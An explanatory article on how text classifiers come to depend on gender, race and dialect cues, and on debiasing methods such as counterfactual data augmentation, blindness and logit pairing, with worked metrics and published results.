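# Debiasing text classifiers for gender and race, and whether it removes causal signal needed for generalisation

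## How text classifiers come to depend on words for gender and race

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment on a news site. Some classifiers change their output when only the group mentioned in the text changes. In a well-known example from *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), a toxicity classifier rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely.

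Group terms are words or names that refer to or signal a gender, race or other social group, such as "gay", "she" and "black". Debiasing is any method meant to reduce how much a model's predictions depend on group terms or group membership. Researchers have proposed many such methods, but some people worry that these methods also discard information a classifier needs.

### Where the association comes from

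Developers train a classifier on texts that people have labelled. The model computes a score for each text, and training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the scores closer to the labels on average. Training gives weight to a word whenever doing so lowers the average error, whether the word makes a comment toxic or merely appears in toxic comments.

The causal effect of a feature on the label is how much the correct label changes when that feature changes and the rest of the text stays the same. A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that comes from how the data arose or were collected, rather than from the feature's effect on the label. In the example from Garg and colleagues, both sentences are harmless, so swapping "gay" for "straight" has zero causal effect, yet the score changes by 96 points.

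One source of such associations is the choice of texts. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced what became known as the identity-term problem to this source. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia Talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked comments as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

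The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the held-out test sample were toxic. If the training set had roughly the same share, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

About 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 10% of all comments. The 58% is approximate because the published percentages are rounded. Some other identity terms showed little or no such skew. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, and "atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in others.

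The model could in principle have used the surrounding words to tell an insult from a plain statement. But the training data contained too few harmless comments with the word "gay" for the shortcut to increase its training error much. Dixon and colleagues therefore added 4,620 almost certainly harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented terms, so that the share of toxic text for each term matched the share in the whole dataset. They balanced the data separately for different comment lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short.

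The test used 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by filling templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and "I hate all …" with different group terms. The variation between terms in the rate of false alarms fell by about 29%. In a control model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen passages, it rose by about 5%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The imbalance was clearly part of the cause, but most of the variation remained after it was corrected.

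A similar skew appears in Civil Comments, a larger dataset that much of the later work uses. According to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023), the comments come from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, and up to ten annotators rated most of them. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released 1.8 million comments with toxicity ratings. For about 450,000 of them, raters also recorded which groups the comment mentioned. Of all comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 28% of those that mention homosexuality, 15% of those that mention men and 14% of those that mention women.

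Annotators can also introduce an association between dialect and class through the labels they assign. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines tweets in African American English, a dialect that is common among Black Americans but not unique to them. A public toxicity tool gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of the dialect understand the first sentence as harmless. In one widely used Twitter dataset, signs of the dialect had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on that dataset flagged 46% of the non-offensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English.

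A correlation like that could simply mean that the tweets differ. To test this, Sap and colleagues had people rate 1,351 tweets, some with a note on the tweet's likely dialect and some without. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone was 0.55 without the note and 0.44 with it, although the wording was the same. The size of the effect is uncertain because some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of all raters were white. The problem extends beyond one dataset. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

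Other correlations reflect real differences in the world, so better sampling and more careful raters would not remove them. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset for training classifiers to infer a person's occupation from an online biography. Most nurses are women, both in the dataset and outside it, so "she" raises the odds that a biography describes a nurse. Changing "she" to "he" in the text would not change the person's job, so the pronoun has no causal effect on the label. It will still help a classifier for as long as the balance of men and women in nursing stays about the same.

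### Measuring the dependence

That balance can change under distribution shift, which occurs when a model is used on data that differs from its training data. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) gives a typical example, in which a model trained on Civil Comments is applied to social media posts from a hate speech dataset. The share of positive labels rises from 8% to about 31%, the writing style changes, and the label changes from "toxic" to "hate speech".

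Several measures describe how a classifier treats groups, and they can give very different results. The invented counts below, for 1,000 comments, are enough to compute most of them.

| Comments | Total | Flagged as toxic | Passed as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay", toxic | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| Contains "gay", harmless | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| No "gay", toxic | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| No "gay", harmless | 800 | 40 | 760 |

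- Overall accuracy is the share of all comments that the classifier gets right: (36 + 36 + 80 + 760) / 1,000 = 91.2%.
- Average group accuracy is the accuracy in each row, averaged with equal weight. The rows score 90%, 60%, 80% and 95%, so the average is about 81%.
- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of those four numbers, 60%.
- Demographic parity holds when the classifier flags the same share of comments in both groups. Here it flags 60 of the 100 comments with "gay" (60%) and 120 of the 900 without it (13%), a gap of about 47 points.
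- Equalised odds holds when both kinds of error are equally common in both groups. False alarms on harmless comments run at 24/60 = 40% with "gay" and 40/800 = 5% without. Misses on toxic comments run at 4/40 = 10% and 20/100 = 20%.

A perfect classifier would satisfy equalised odds on these counts but fail demographic parity, because 40% of the comments with "gay" are toxic, against 11% of the others. Accuracy can also mislead. The Twitter classifier that Sap and colleagues trained was more accurate on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), but raised about five times as many false alarms for offensiveness on African American English. Equalised odds detects this difference, but how well it does so depends on the labels. If annotators mark harmless comments as toxic, a classifier that copies them is scored as making no errors.

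Counterfactual fairness works on single texts instead of rates. Write f(x) for the classifier's score on a text x, and Φ(x) for the set of versions of x that mention a different group. In the definition that Garg and colleagues use, the classifier is counterfactually fair, up to a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x).

Φ(x) is the set of texts made by swapping group terms in x, for example "gay" for "straight". The scores for the two sentences at the start differ by 0.96, which is more than any reasonable ε allows. The table of counts can't show whether a classifier passes this test, because it includes no swapped texts.

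A classifier can satisfy equalised odds and still change its scores when one group term is swapped for another, or the reverse. Suppose two group terms occur in entirely different kinds of sentence. A model could classify every sentence in the data correctly, which satisfies equalised odds, and misclassify every sentence with the terms swapped. Another model could give both versions of every sentence the same score but be right only on the sentences where one of the terms naturally occurs, so its error rates would differ between the groups.

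### How far the problem persists

Developers acted early to fix this problem in the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, Google's public comment-scoring service, using a repair of the kind that Dixon and colleagues proposed. Borkan and colleagues compared the classifier before and after the repair. They measured how often a harmless template sentence containing a given term scored as less toxic than a toxic sentence without the term. The figure rose from 43%, which is worse than chance, to 91% for "homosexual", and from 57% to 84% for "gay". On real comments, the gains were mostly limited to short ones, where the added training text was concentrated.

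Surana's results suggest that ordinary training still produces the same pattern. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 Civil Comments and tested it on 20,000 more. The overall error rate was 5.35%. Compared with comments that mention no group, the error rate was about 20 percentage points higher on comments that mention white people, about 17 points higher on those that mention Black people and about 16 points higher on those that mention gay people. It was only 4 points higher on comments that mention women and 5 points higher on those that mention men.

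Part of this excess probably arises because comments about groups are harder to classify, being more often toxic and more often borderline. But toxic comments that mention white people scored above harmless comments that mention no group 95% of the time, whereas harmless comments that mention white people scored below toxic comments that mention no group only 78% of the time. This asymmetry is what one would expect if mentioning the group itself raises the score.

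Surana also looked at calibration, meaning how closely a model's scores match the real frequency of toxic comments. Among comments that a well-calibrated model scores at 0.8, about 80% are toxic. The average mismatch was 0.010 on comments that mention no group and ranged from 0.039 to 0.144 across the eight groups studied. The usual method tends to overestimate this mismatch in small samples, and the test set had only 83 comments that mention Jewish people, the group with the largest mismatch, so the true differences may be smaller.

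The two alternative training methods in the study did not simply fix things:

- Reweighting, which gives more weight to examples from rare groups, made harmless comments about all eight groups less likely to outrank toxic ones. It also roughly tripled the extra calibration mismatch for comments that mention white people, from 0.077 to 0.232.
- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss, removed any clear difference in calibration between groups. It did so by making calibration poor everywhere, with a mismatch of 0.118 even on comments that mention no group.

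Both methods also gave toxicity scores above 0.99 to between 1.5% and 4.3% of the harmless comments about white, Muslim or gay people, while standard training gave such scores to none. With either method, a site that automatically removes comments scoring above 0.99 would delete some harmless ones that it would have kept with standard training.

Many sites now instead ask a large language model directly whether a comment is toxic. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the answers of 56 language models to 2,000 prompts built on Civil Comments, half of which mention Black people and half white people. The demographic parity gap between the halves ranged from zero to 76 points and exceeded ten points in 23 of the models.

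A model can have a small gap and still classify poorly. Four models had a gap of zero and an accuracy of 70.6%, which is what a program would get by answering "not toxic" every time, since 29.4% of the comments were toxic. The most accurate of the 56 models reached only 72.2%, with a gap of 9 points. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their gaps are probably a poor guide to the size of the gaps in the strongest systems of late 2026.

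Kher and colleagues also had 16 somewhat newer open models guess occupations from 30,000 biographies. They measured the gap as the share of predictions that would have to change for men and women to get the same mix of occupations. It ranged from 13% to 29%. The most accurate model was right 74.6% of the time and had a gap of 23.5%. Men and women do hold different jobs, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap, and these figures are better read as an upper limit on the problem.

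Swapping the group named in a sentence gives cleaner evidence. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *When to Invoke* with GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3.1-8B, both fairly old models, using sentences that express hatred indirectly. In one example, otherwise identical sentences scored 0.88 when they named Black people, 0.82 when they named immigrants and 0.69 when they named white people. On one of the datasets, the variance of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores across groups averaged between 0.11 and 0.12, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the scale.

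Ren and colleagues reduced the variance to roughly 0.0001 with a prompt that instructs the model to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other. They evaluated only whether the scores were consistent, not whether they were right, so it is hard to know whether the model became better at judging hatred or just followed the instruction.

### The worry about lost signal

Most debiasing methods push a classifier towards giving the same answer whichever group a text mentions. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), for instance, adds copies of the training texts with the group terms swapped and the labels kept. Concept erasure edits the model's internal representation so that a concept such as gender can no longer be read from it. If the association is purely spurious, losing it seems like a clear gain. The worry is that it is sometimes something more, and that a classifier without it will do worse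 once the data change. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Group terms sometimes carry causal information about the label. In some texts, changing the group changes the correct answer, as when "That's so gay" is an insult and "That's so straight" is not.
2. Debiasing removes this causal information along with the spurious correlation.
3. Without the causal information, the classifier performs worse under distribution shift than it would have if it had kept it.

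## Swapping gender and race terms in the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the texts that a classifier learns from and leaves the classifier itself alone. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the method its name and a simple definition. Let D be the training data, a set of pairs (x, y) in which x is a text and y its label, and let c be a function that swaps the group terms in a text. The augmented data are

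D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}.

Each text appears in the training data twice, once as written and once with its gender or race terms swapped, and both versions have the original label. For example, if a biography labelled "nurse" contains "She works at a children's hospital", the copy contains "He works at a children's hospital" and is also labelled "nurse".

### The effect on the counts

Suppose 100 comments contain "gay", 60 of them toxic, and another 100 contain "straight", 10 of them toxic. Swapping the two words puts "straight" in the first hundred comments and "gay" in the second hundred.

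| Training data | Toxic comments with "gay" | Toxic comments with "straight" |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Swapped copies only | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Originals and copies | 70 of 200 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

With originals and copies together, neither word predicts the label. If one term appears in n₁ texts with a toxic share of p₁ and the other in n₂ texts with a share of p₂, both end up with the share (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂) / (n₁ + n₂). The more common term counts for more in this average. If 900 comments contained "straight" instead of 100, and 10% of them were still toxic, the shared rate would be (60 + 90) / 1,000 = 15%.

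Every sentence with "gay" is paired with a copy that has "straight" instead and the same label, so training favours equal scores for the two. Log loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If both sentences in a pair are harmless and the model gives them toxicity probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the total loss is −ln 0.02 − ln 0.98 ≈ 3.93. Scoring both at 0.5 would reduce it to 1.39, and scoring both near zero would bring it close to zero.

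*FairLangProc*, a software package for debiasing language models (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025), offers a two-sided version of swapping that keeps both the originals and the swapped copies, and a one-sided version that keeps only the copies. One-sided swapping on its own reverses the skew, as the middle row of the table shows, so it makes more sense as further training for a model that has already learned the original skew.

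A third option achieves the same balance without doubling the data. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) swap the terms in each document with a probability of one half and keep only the result. In the example, about 50 comments with "gay" would stay as they are, 30 of them toxic, and about 50 comments with "straight" would become comments with "gay", 5 of them toxic, so 35% of the comments with "gay" would again be toxic. Hall Maudslay and colleagues preferred this method because duplicated text has odd statistics, such as nearly every word occurring an even number of times, which never happens in natural writing.

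All these versions assume that every swapped copy should keep the original's label. Suppose 20 of the 60 toxic comments with "gay" were remarks like "That's so gay". Their copies, "That's so straight", would be labelled toxic despite being harmless, so 20 of the 70 toxic labels on comments with "straight" would be wrong. The correct toxicity rate for comments with "straight" would be 25%, and training would teach the classifier to ignore a difference that matters. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

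### Building the swap

The function c starts as a dictionary of word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" or "actor" and "actress". Lu and colleagues compiled 124 pairs by hand. Swapping some of them changes more than gender. "Bachelor" becomes "spinster", which is less flattering, and "governor" becomes "matron", which is a different job. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object to pairing "manager" with "manageress", because "manager" has become gender-neutral. They also point out that words like "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no natural counterpart, and that a list of pairs leaves out people who are neither men nor women.

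Even swapping pronouns requires some grammatical information. "Her" corresponds to "him" when it is an object and to "his" when it is a possessive, so "her teacher was proud of her" should become "his teacher was proud of him". Lu and colleagues choose between the two with part-of-speech tags, which mark each word's grammatical role. Simple dictionaries are still around, such as the sample in Pérez-Peralta and colleagues' package, which pairs "his" with "hers" and would turn "his teacher" into "hers teacher".

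Proper nouns cause a different problem, since a plain swap would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth". Lu and colleagues therefore leave a gendered word alone if it refers to the same person as a proper noun. Hall Maudslay and colleagues noticed that this exception can make the bias worse. In a passage such as "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive", the word "he" refers to Tom, so the copy keeps it and the training data then link "he" to "executive" twice.

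Their solution is to swap first names too. They took names from US Social Security records, which list how many boys and how many girls received each name, and paired the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender. A good partner has to match in two ways:

- It should be about as specific to one gender. If "John" were the partner of "Taylor", a name that both men and women have, many swaps would turn one man's name into another.
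- It should be about as common. If "James" became "Sybil", the rare name "Sybil" would appear mostly in contexts that used to be about men, and would become a new signal for them.

An algorithm then picks the set of pairs with the smallest total mismatch. Because "Rose" and "Mark" are also ordinary words, the method first uses software to identify which words in a text are names.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested swapping on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the texts around it. Before debiasing, the words most associated with men and those most associated with women formed two clear clusters. Swapping names as well as gendered words reduced the purity of these clusters by 58% on a collection of news text and 39% on Wikipedia, much more than any method that left names alone. But a classifier trained on some of these words could still predict whether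 the others had originally leaned male or female, with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues don't think all such associations should be removed, because some may reflect real causal links. For example, "engineer" and "car" might both lean male but also be related for reasons that have little to do with gender.

Developers could also replace every name in the training data with a placeholder. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) objects that real texts aren't anonymous, so names and their associations return as soon as the model is in use.

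Languages with grammatical gender need more work, because changing one noun forces changes elsewhere. In Spanish, "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled male engineer) has to become "la ingeniera experta", with all three words altered. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, handle this in four steps:

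1. Parse the sentence to find each word's dictionary form, its grammatical tags and its links to other words.
2. Change the gender tag of one noun that refers to a person.
3. Use a statistical model of grammatical agreement to infer which other tags must change with it.
4. Generate the new word forms from the new tags.

The method produced the right form for about 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the noun changed in step 2. It can fail when nouns are joined by "and". In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it may change the first noun but not the second, because nothing in the grammar shows that both describe the same man. Zmigrod and colleagues report that training on the converted sentences reduced gender stereotyping in language models by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages.

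### Why race is harder to swap

Gender terms are fairly easy to swap in English because most mentions use a pronoun or one of a limited number of nouns, and the word usually has one obvious counterpart. Racial terms are harder because English has no pronouns for race and there are more than two groups. With six racial categories, each mention has five possible replacements. Garg and colleagues trained with 35 terms for various social groups, which gives 34 replacements for each mention. If all of them were added, the new examples would far outnumber the originals, so methods with many terms usually pick replacements at random.

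Many identity terms also have other meanings. A dictionary that swaps "black" for "Asian" turns "black coffee" into "Asian coffee", and one that swaps "straight" for "gay" turns "go straight home" into "go gay home". Garg and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

Swapping names instead of explicit terms makes it hard to change only one attribute, because a name can signal race, gender, religion and age at once. In 2019, Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested extending their method from gender to race, and said that as far as they knew nobody had tried. They also expected suitable pairs to be hard to find. The Social Security records that made their gender pairs possible don't classify names by race.

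Swapping terms from a list of group terms cannot address bias linked to dialect, because text can be in a dialect without naming a group. Sap and colleagues' example "I saw his ass yesterday" contains no race term to swap.

### Swaps written by language models

One way around the limits of dictionaries is to train a model to do the rewriting. For *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) collected 98,583 rewrites by human annotators and trained a model on them. The model takes a text, a word in it that refers to a group, and a target group, and rewrites everything that has to change. It covers gender, age and six racial and ethnic categories from the US census. For example, given the phrase "black Austin Powers" and the target "Asian", it produces "Asian Austin Powers".

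Qian and colleagues do not change words such as "surgeon" and "pink", because these are only statistically associated with a gender and the aim is to break such associations. They do change names, which are also only indirect signs of race or gender, because earlier work had found this useful.

The rewriting can change facts. For example, a passage about Queen Victoria and her mother becomes one about "King Victor", who never existed. Qian and colleagues accept this for research purposes and keep the original labels, assuming that the group mentioned has little or no effect on most of the tasks they study. That seems safe for a restaurant review, since "Sue's restaurant was to die for" is just as positive with another name, but it is less obviously safe for hate speech. On standard language-understanding tasks, models trained on rewritten data changed their predictions less often when the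 group mentioned changed, and performed about as well as models trained on the original data. However, the same model rewrote the texts for both training and the fairness test, so any kind of mention it misses would be missing from both.

More recent methods use general-purpose language models. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, start with a dictionary swap and then use Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, to rephrase each sentence with more context. They run the results through the small model they want to debias and discard the 30% for which its uncertainty about the meaning is highest. This is meant to avoid the damage that stilted, swapped sentences can do to a model's general command of language.

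That damage was large in their tests on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that many classifiers build on. The language score is the percentage of test items on which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one. It fell from 79.9 to 68.4 after training on plain swaps, but only to 78.7 with the richer sentences. The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model prefers a stereotyped continuation, and its ideal value is 50. It fell from 60.0 to 58.6 with plain swaps and to 57.8 with the richer sentences, so the main gain over plain swaps was in fluency. When Parihar and colleagues trained the models to classify biographies, the new method reduced the gender gap about as much as plain swapping did.

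Extra context also creates a new risk for classifiers. A dictionary swap changes a few words, but a free rephrasing could make an insult milder or harsher, so that its label no longer fits and nobody notices. Parihar and colleagues use unlabelled news commentary for debiasing, so they don't test this. They also cover only men and women, and leave race to future research.

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the original text. A language model breaks each text into short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. It then swaps gendered words, rewrites the statements that determine the label, and turns the result back into prose. The new text therefore gets a new label, whereas CDA keeps the old one. BERT's stereotype score was 51.4 after further training on movie reviews and these rewritten texts, compared with 58.6 after training on the reviews alone. Because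 the method makes several changes at once, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from swapping gender.

A fluent rewrite can still introduce unintended changes. In one of Jin and colleagues' own examples, the language model rewrote a description of a woman on the phone to her boyfriend as "A man talks to his boyfriend". Because it left "boyfriend" unchanged, the model altered the person's apparent sexual orientation along with their gender. Lu's dictionary would have changed "boyfriend" to "girlfriend" as well.

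### Early results

Lu and colleagues first tested CDA on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same thing. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a system should link "he" to "doctor" as strongly as it would link "she". They measured bias as the average size of the difference between the scores for these two links across a list of occupations. In one system, CDA reduced bias from 3.00 to 1.03, while F1, a standard measure of accuracy on this task, rose from 67.20 to 67.40. In a second system, bias fell from 2.95 to 0.93 and F1 from 69.10 to 69.02.

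They also tracked a system's error and bias during training. The bias rose as the error fell, which fits the idea that the association helps a model predict its training data. With CDA, the bias levelled off much lower.

In a language model, the cruder method of swapping every gendered word reduced bias by 85%, compared with 46% when words that refer to proper nouns kept their gender. The gap is partly an artefact, because the bias test also swapped every gendered word. But it also fits Hall Maudslay and colleagues' objection that exempting those words leaves many stereotyped sentences in place.

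Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied gender swapping to a text classifier. They used 18,000 tweets collected by searching for terms common in sexist posts, a third of which were labelled sexist. A classifier trained on these tweets flagged "You are a good woman" as sexist. To measure this bias, they generated 576 pairs of sentences from templates, with each pair differing only in gender, and compared the error rates for the male and female versions.

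Swapping helped most in the simpler of Park and colleagues' two recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The difference in the rate of false alarms fell from 25.4 to 4.0 percentage points, and the difference in the rate of misses from 30.1 to 4.4. In the other two models, these differences fell by 46% to 68%. The simpler network's AUC on the original test tweets dropped slightly, from 0.887 to 0.879. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sexist tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

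Park and colleagues suspect that debiasing sometimes keeps a model from using informative features, an early form of the worry about lost signal. Their results can't show whether this is right, because the test tweets have the same skew as the training tweets, so a model that only gave up a spurious shortcut should also do slightly worse on them. Keeping the original label after swapping gender terms is also doubtful in this task, since a sexist remark about women may not be sexist when it is about men.

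The simpler network still wasn't a good classifier, even with nearly equal error rates. Swapping only raised its AUC on the template sentences from 0.633 to 0.657, where 0.5 means it tells abuse from harmless text no better than chance. Training it first on a larger and more carefully collected set of 60,000 tweets, 18.5% of them abusive or hateful, helped more, raising the AUC to 0.761 without any swapping. Combining both steps with debiased word embeddings raised it to 0.854.

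### Blindness and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared augmentation with two similar methods. The simpler one, blindness, replaces every listed group term with the same placeholder, both in training and in use. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" become identical inputs, so they must get the same score. Blindness can't handle cases where more than one word has to change, as in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", and other words in a text may still reveal the group.

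The other relative, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training objective. A classifier of this kind first computes a number g(x), called the logit, and then converts it into a probability f(x) between 0 and 1. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, ln[f(x) / (1 − f(x))]. Training minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|,

where both sums run over the training texts, J is the ordinary loss, and E is the average over swapped versions x′ of the text x. To save computation, the method draws one random swap per text instead of averaging over all of them. The number λ sets how heavily differences between swapped versions count.

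For the two sentences above, the original scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.89 and −3.89. With λ = 1, the penalty for this pair is the difference between the logits, 7.78, which is about twice the ordinary loss of 3.91 for wrongly scoring the harmless sentence at 0.98. The penalty is zero only when both versions get the same score.

Logit pairing does not assign a label to the swapped text, but in practice it makes the same assumption as augmentation, because the original text has a label and the penalty pulls the swapped version toward the same score. Its advantage is that a developer can choose a small λ to allow some difference between groups or a large one to allow almost none.

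Garg and colleagues trained each kind of model ten times on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, using convolutional networks, an older and fairly simple design. They used 35 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues' list for training and held out 12 others to test whether the methods would generalise. They measured fairness as the average change in score when one identity term replaces another in short harmless comments from a different forum, where such terms are more common. The last two columns below show how much the share of correct decisions differs between comments with different terms, averaged over all pairs of terms.

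| Method | Score change, training terms | Score change, held-out terms | Difference in toxic comments caught | Difference in harmless comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
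| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

Surprisingly, augmentation reduced the score change by only about a tenth, and on harmless template sentences the change rose from 0.180 to 0.226. "Some people are gay" still scored 0.82. Based on the counts, we would expect a much larger effect, but that reasoning applies to a model that fits a fully balanced dataset. With 35 terms, a limited number of copies covers only a small part of the possible swaps, and ordinary loss encourages equal scores only indirectly. That is probably why the explicit penalty worked so much better.

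None of the methods helped much with terms that weren't on the training list. Even the strongest logit pairing reduced the score change on those terms by only about a sixth, so if a developer leaves a group off the list, most of the score change for that group will remain.

Blindness and logit pairing also reach equal scores in different ways. With blindness, the placeholder takes on the average toxicity of comments that mention any listed group. "Some people are gay" drops from 0.98 to 0.61, but "Some people are straight" rises from 0.02 to 0.61, so a site that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would delete both. With logit pairing at λ = 5, both sentences score 0.14, and the network represents the group terms almost identically. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity between their internal vectors was 0.87, compared with 0.25 after ordinary training.

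Overall AUC hardly changed, ranging from 0.962 to 0.964 across the models. Group terms are rare in Wikipedia comments ("gay" appeared in 0.5% of those that Dixon and colleagues studied), so a method could make a classifier much worse on comments that mention groups while barely changing its overall AUC.

On those comments, the methods that made scores most equal were better at recognising harmless comments but worse at catching toxic ones. Garg and colleagues attribute part of the drop in toxic comments caught to asymmetric counterfactuals. Even a variant that applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments gave toxic ones nearly equal scores across groups. The table also shows that blindness and strong logit pairing roughly halved the differences between groups in harmless comments passed, but increased the differences in toxic comments caught.

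### Gender information outside the swapped words

Swapping also leaves a great deal of group information in the text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, separate two ways of measuring a gender gap. For biographies of people with occupation y, the statistical gap compares real women with real men:

P(prediction is y | woman, occupation y) − P(prediction is y | man, occupation y).

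The causal gap compares each biography with its own swapped version:

P(prediction is y | text edited to female, occupation y) − P(prediction is y | text edited to male, occupation y).

Measuring bias by comparing predictions for real men and women can give the opposite sign to measuring it causally, by swapping the gender terms in a text. In one example, a simple model recognised real male DJs 11.5 percentage points more often than real female DJs, yet changing a DJ's biography to female terms made recognition slightly more likely. Studies of counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) mostly report causal measures, which resemble the training method. Chen and colleagues found only one earlier study of language models, by Garg and colleagues, that used both kinds of measure.

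They trained ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on about 256,000 biographies covering 28 occupations. The gaps below are root mean squares over the occupations, in percentage points. Reweighting uses weights that depend on how common each combination of gender and occupation is.

| Training | Accuracy | Statistical gap | Causal gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.49% | 7.85 | 2.57 |
| CDA | 95.47% | 7.27 | 0.21 |
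| Reweighting | 95.26% | 4.27 | 0.39 |
| Reweighting and CDA | 95.43% | 4.30 | 0.14 |

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) removed more than 90% of the causal gap. The statistical gap fell slightly, but the drop is within the variation between training runs, so it may be due to chance.

Pronouns are only one sign of gender. Chen and colleagues showed this with a simple model that adds up a weight for each word in a biography. When they set the weights of all the listed gender words to zero, the causal gap necessarily vanished, but most occupations still had a statistical gap. Men and women in the same job may mention different specialities, employers or interests, and these words can raise or lower the score. Some of them may be real evidence about the occupation, so the remaining gap may not all be bias.

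On toxic comments about men and women, CDA again reduced the causal gap, from 0.89 to 0.25 points with BERT. The statistical gap widened from −2.79 to −3.02, where a negative gap means that the model flagged a smaller share of comments about women than about men. But comments about women were also less often toxic in the training data (10.0% compared with 12.1%), so if the test data are similar, a perfect classifier would have a gap of about −2.1. Reweighting moved the statistical gap past this value to −1.44 and increased the causal gap to 1.44. Combining reweighting with CDA gave a statistical gap of −1.76 and a causal gap of 0.33.

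The timing of the swapping also matters. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) swapped gendered words during pre-training, when a model learns general language before being trained for a task. They tested whether a BERT model judged sentences such as "A nurse is walking" to be closer to "A woman is walking" than to "A man is walking". The correlation between these judgments and the real share of women in each occupation fell from 0.56 to 0.06. On biographies, however, the link between errors and the gender balance of an occupation did not weaken (0.29 before, 0.32 after).

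Chen and colleagues found the same with a version of ALBERT that Webster and colleagues had released. After ordinary training on biographies, its causal gap was 2.85 points, no better than the 2.57 of a model without swapped pre-training. Adding swapped copies of the biographies reduced the gap to 0.22. The statistical gap was still 7.56 points, because the model could still use the other signs of gender in the biographies.

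## Erasing gender and race from a model's internal representation

Swapping group terms also leaves an author's writing style unchanged, and style can reveal the author's race, gender or age. *The Authors Matter* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) shows two nearly identical cheerful tweets about visiting a friend's new home. A sentiment classifier labelled the tweet with "Yes, I going to be a great guest!" positive and the one with "Yup, I goin to be a great guest!" negative. "Yup" and "goin" are more common among African American writers and don't change the tweet's mood.

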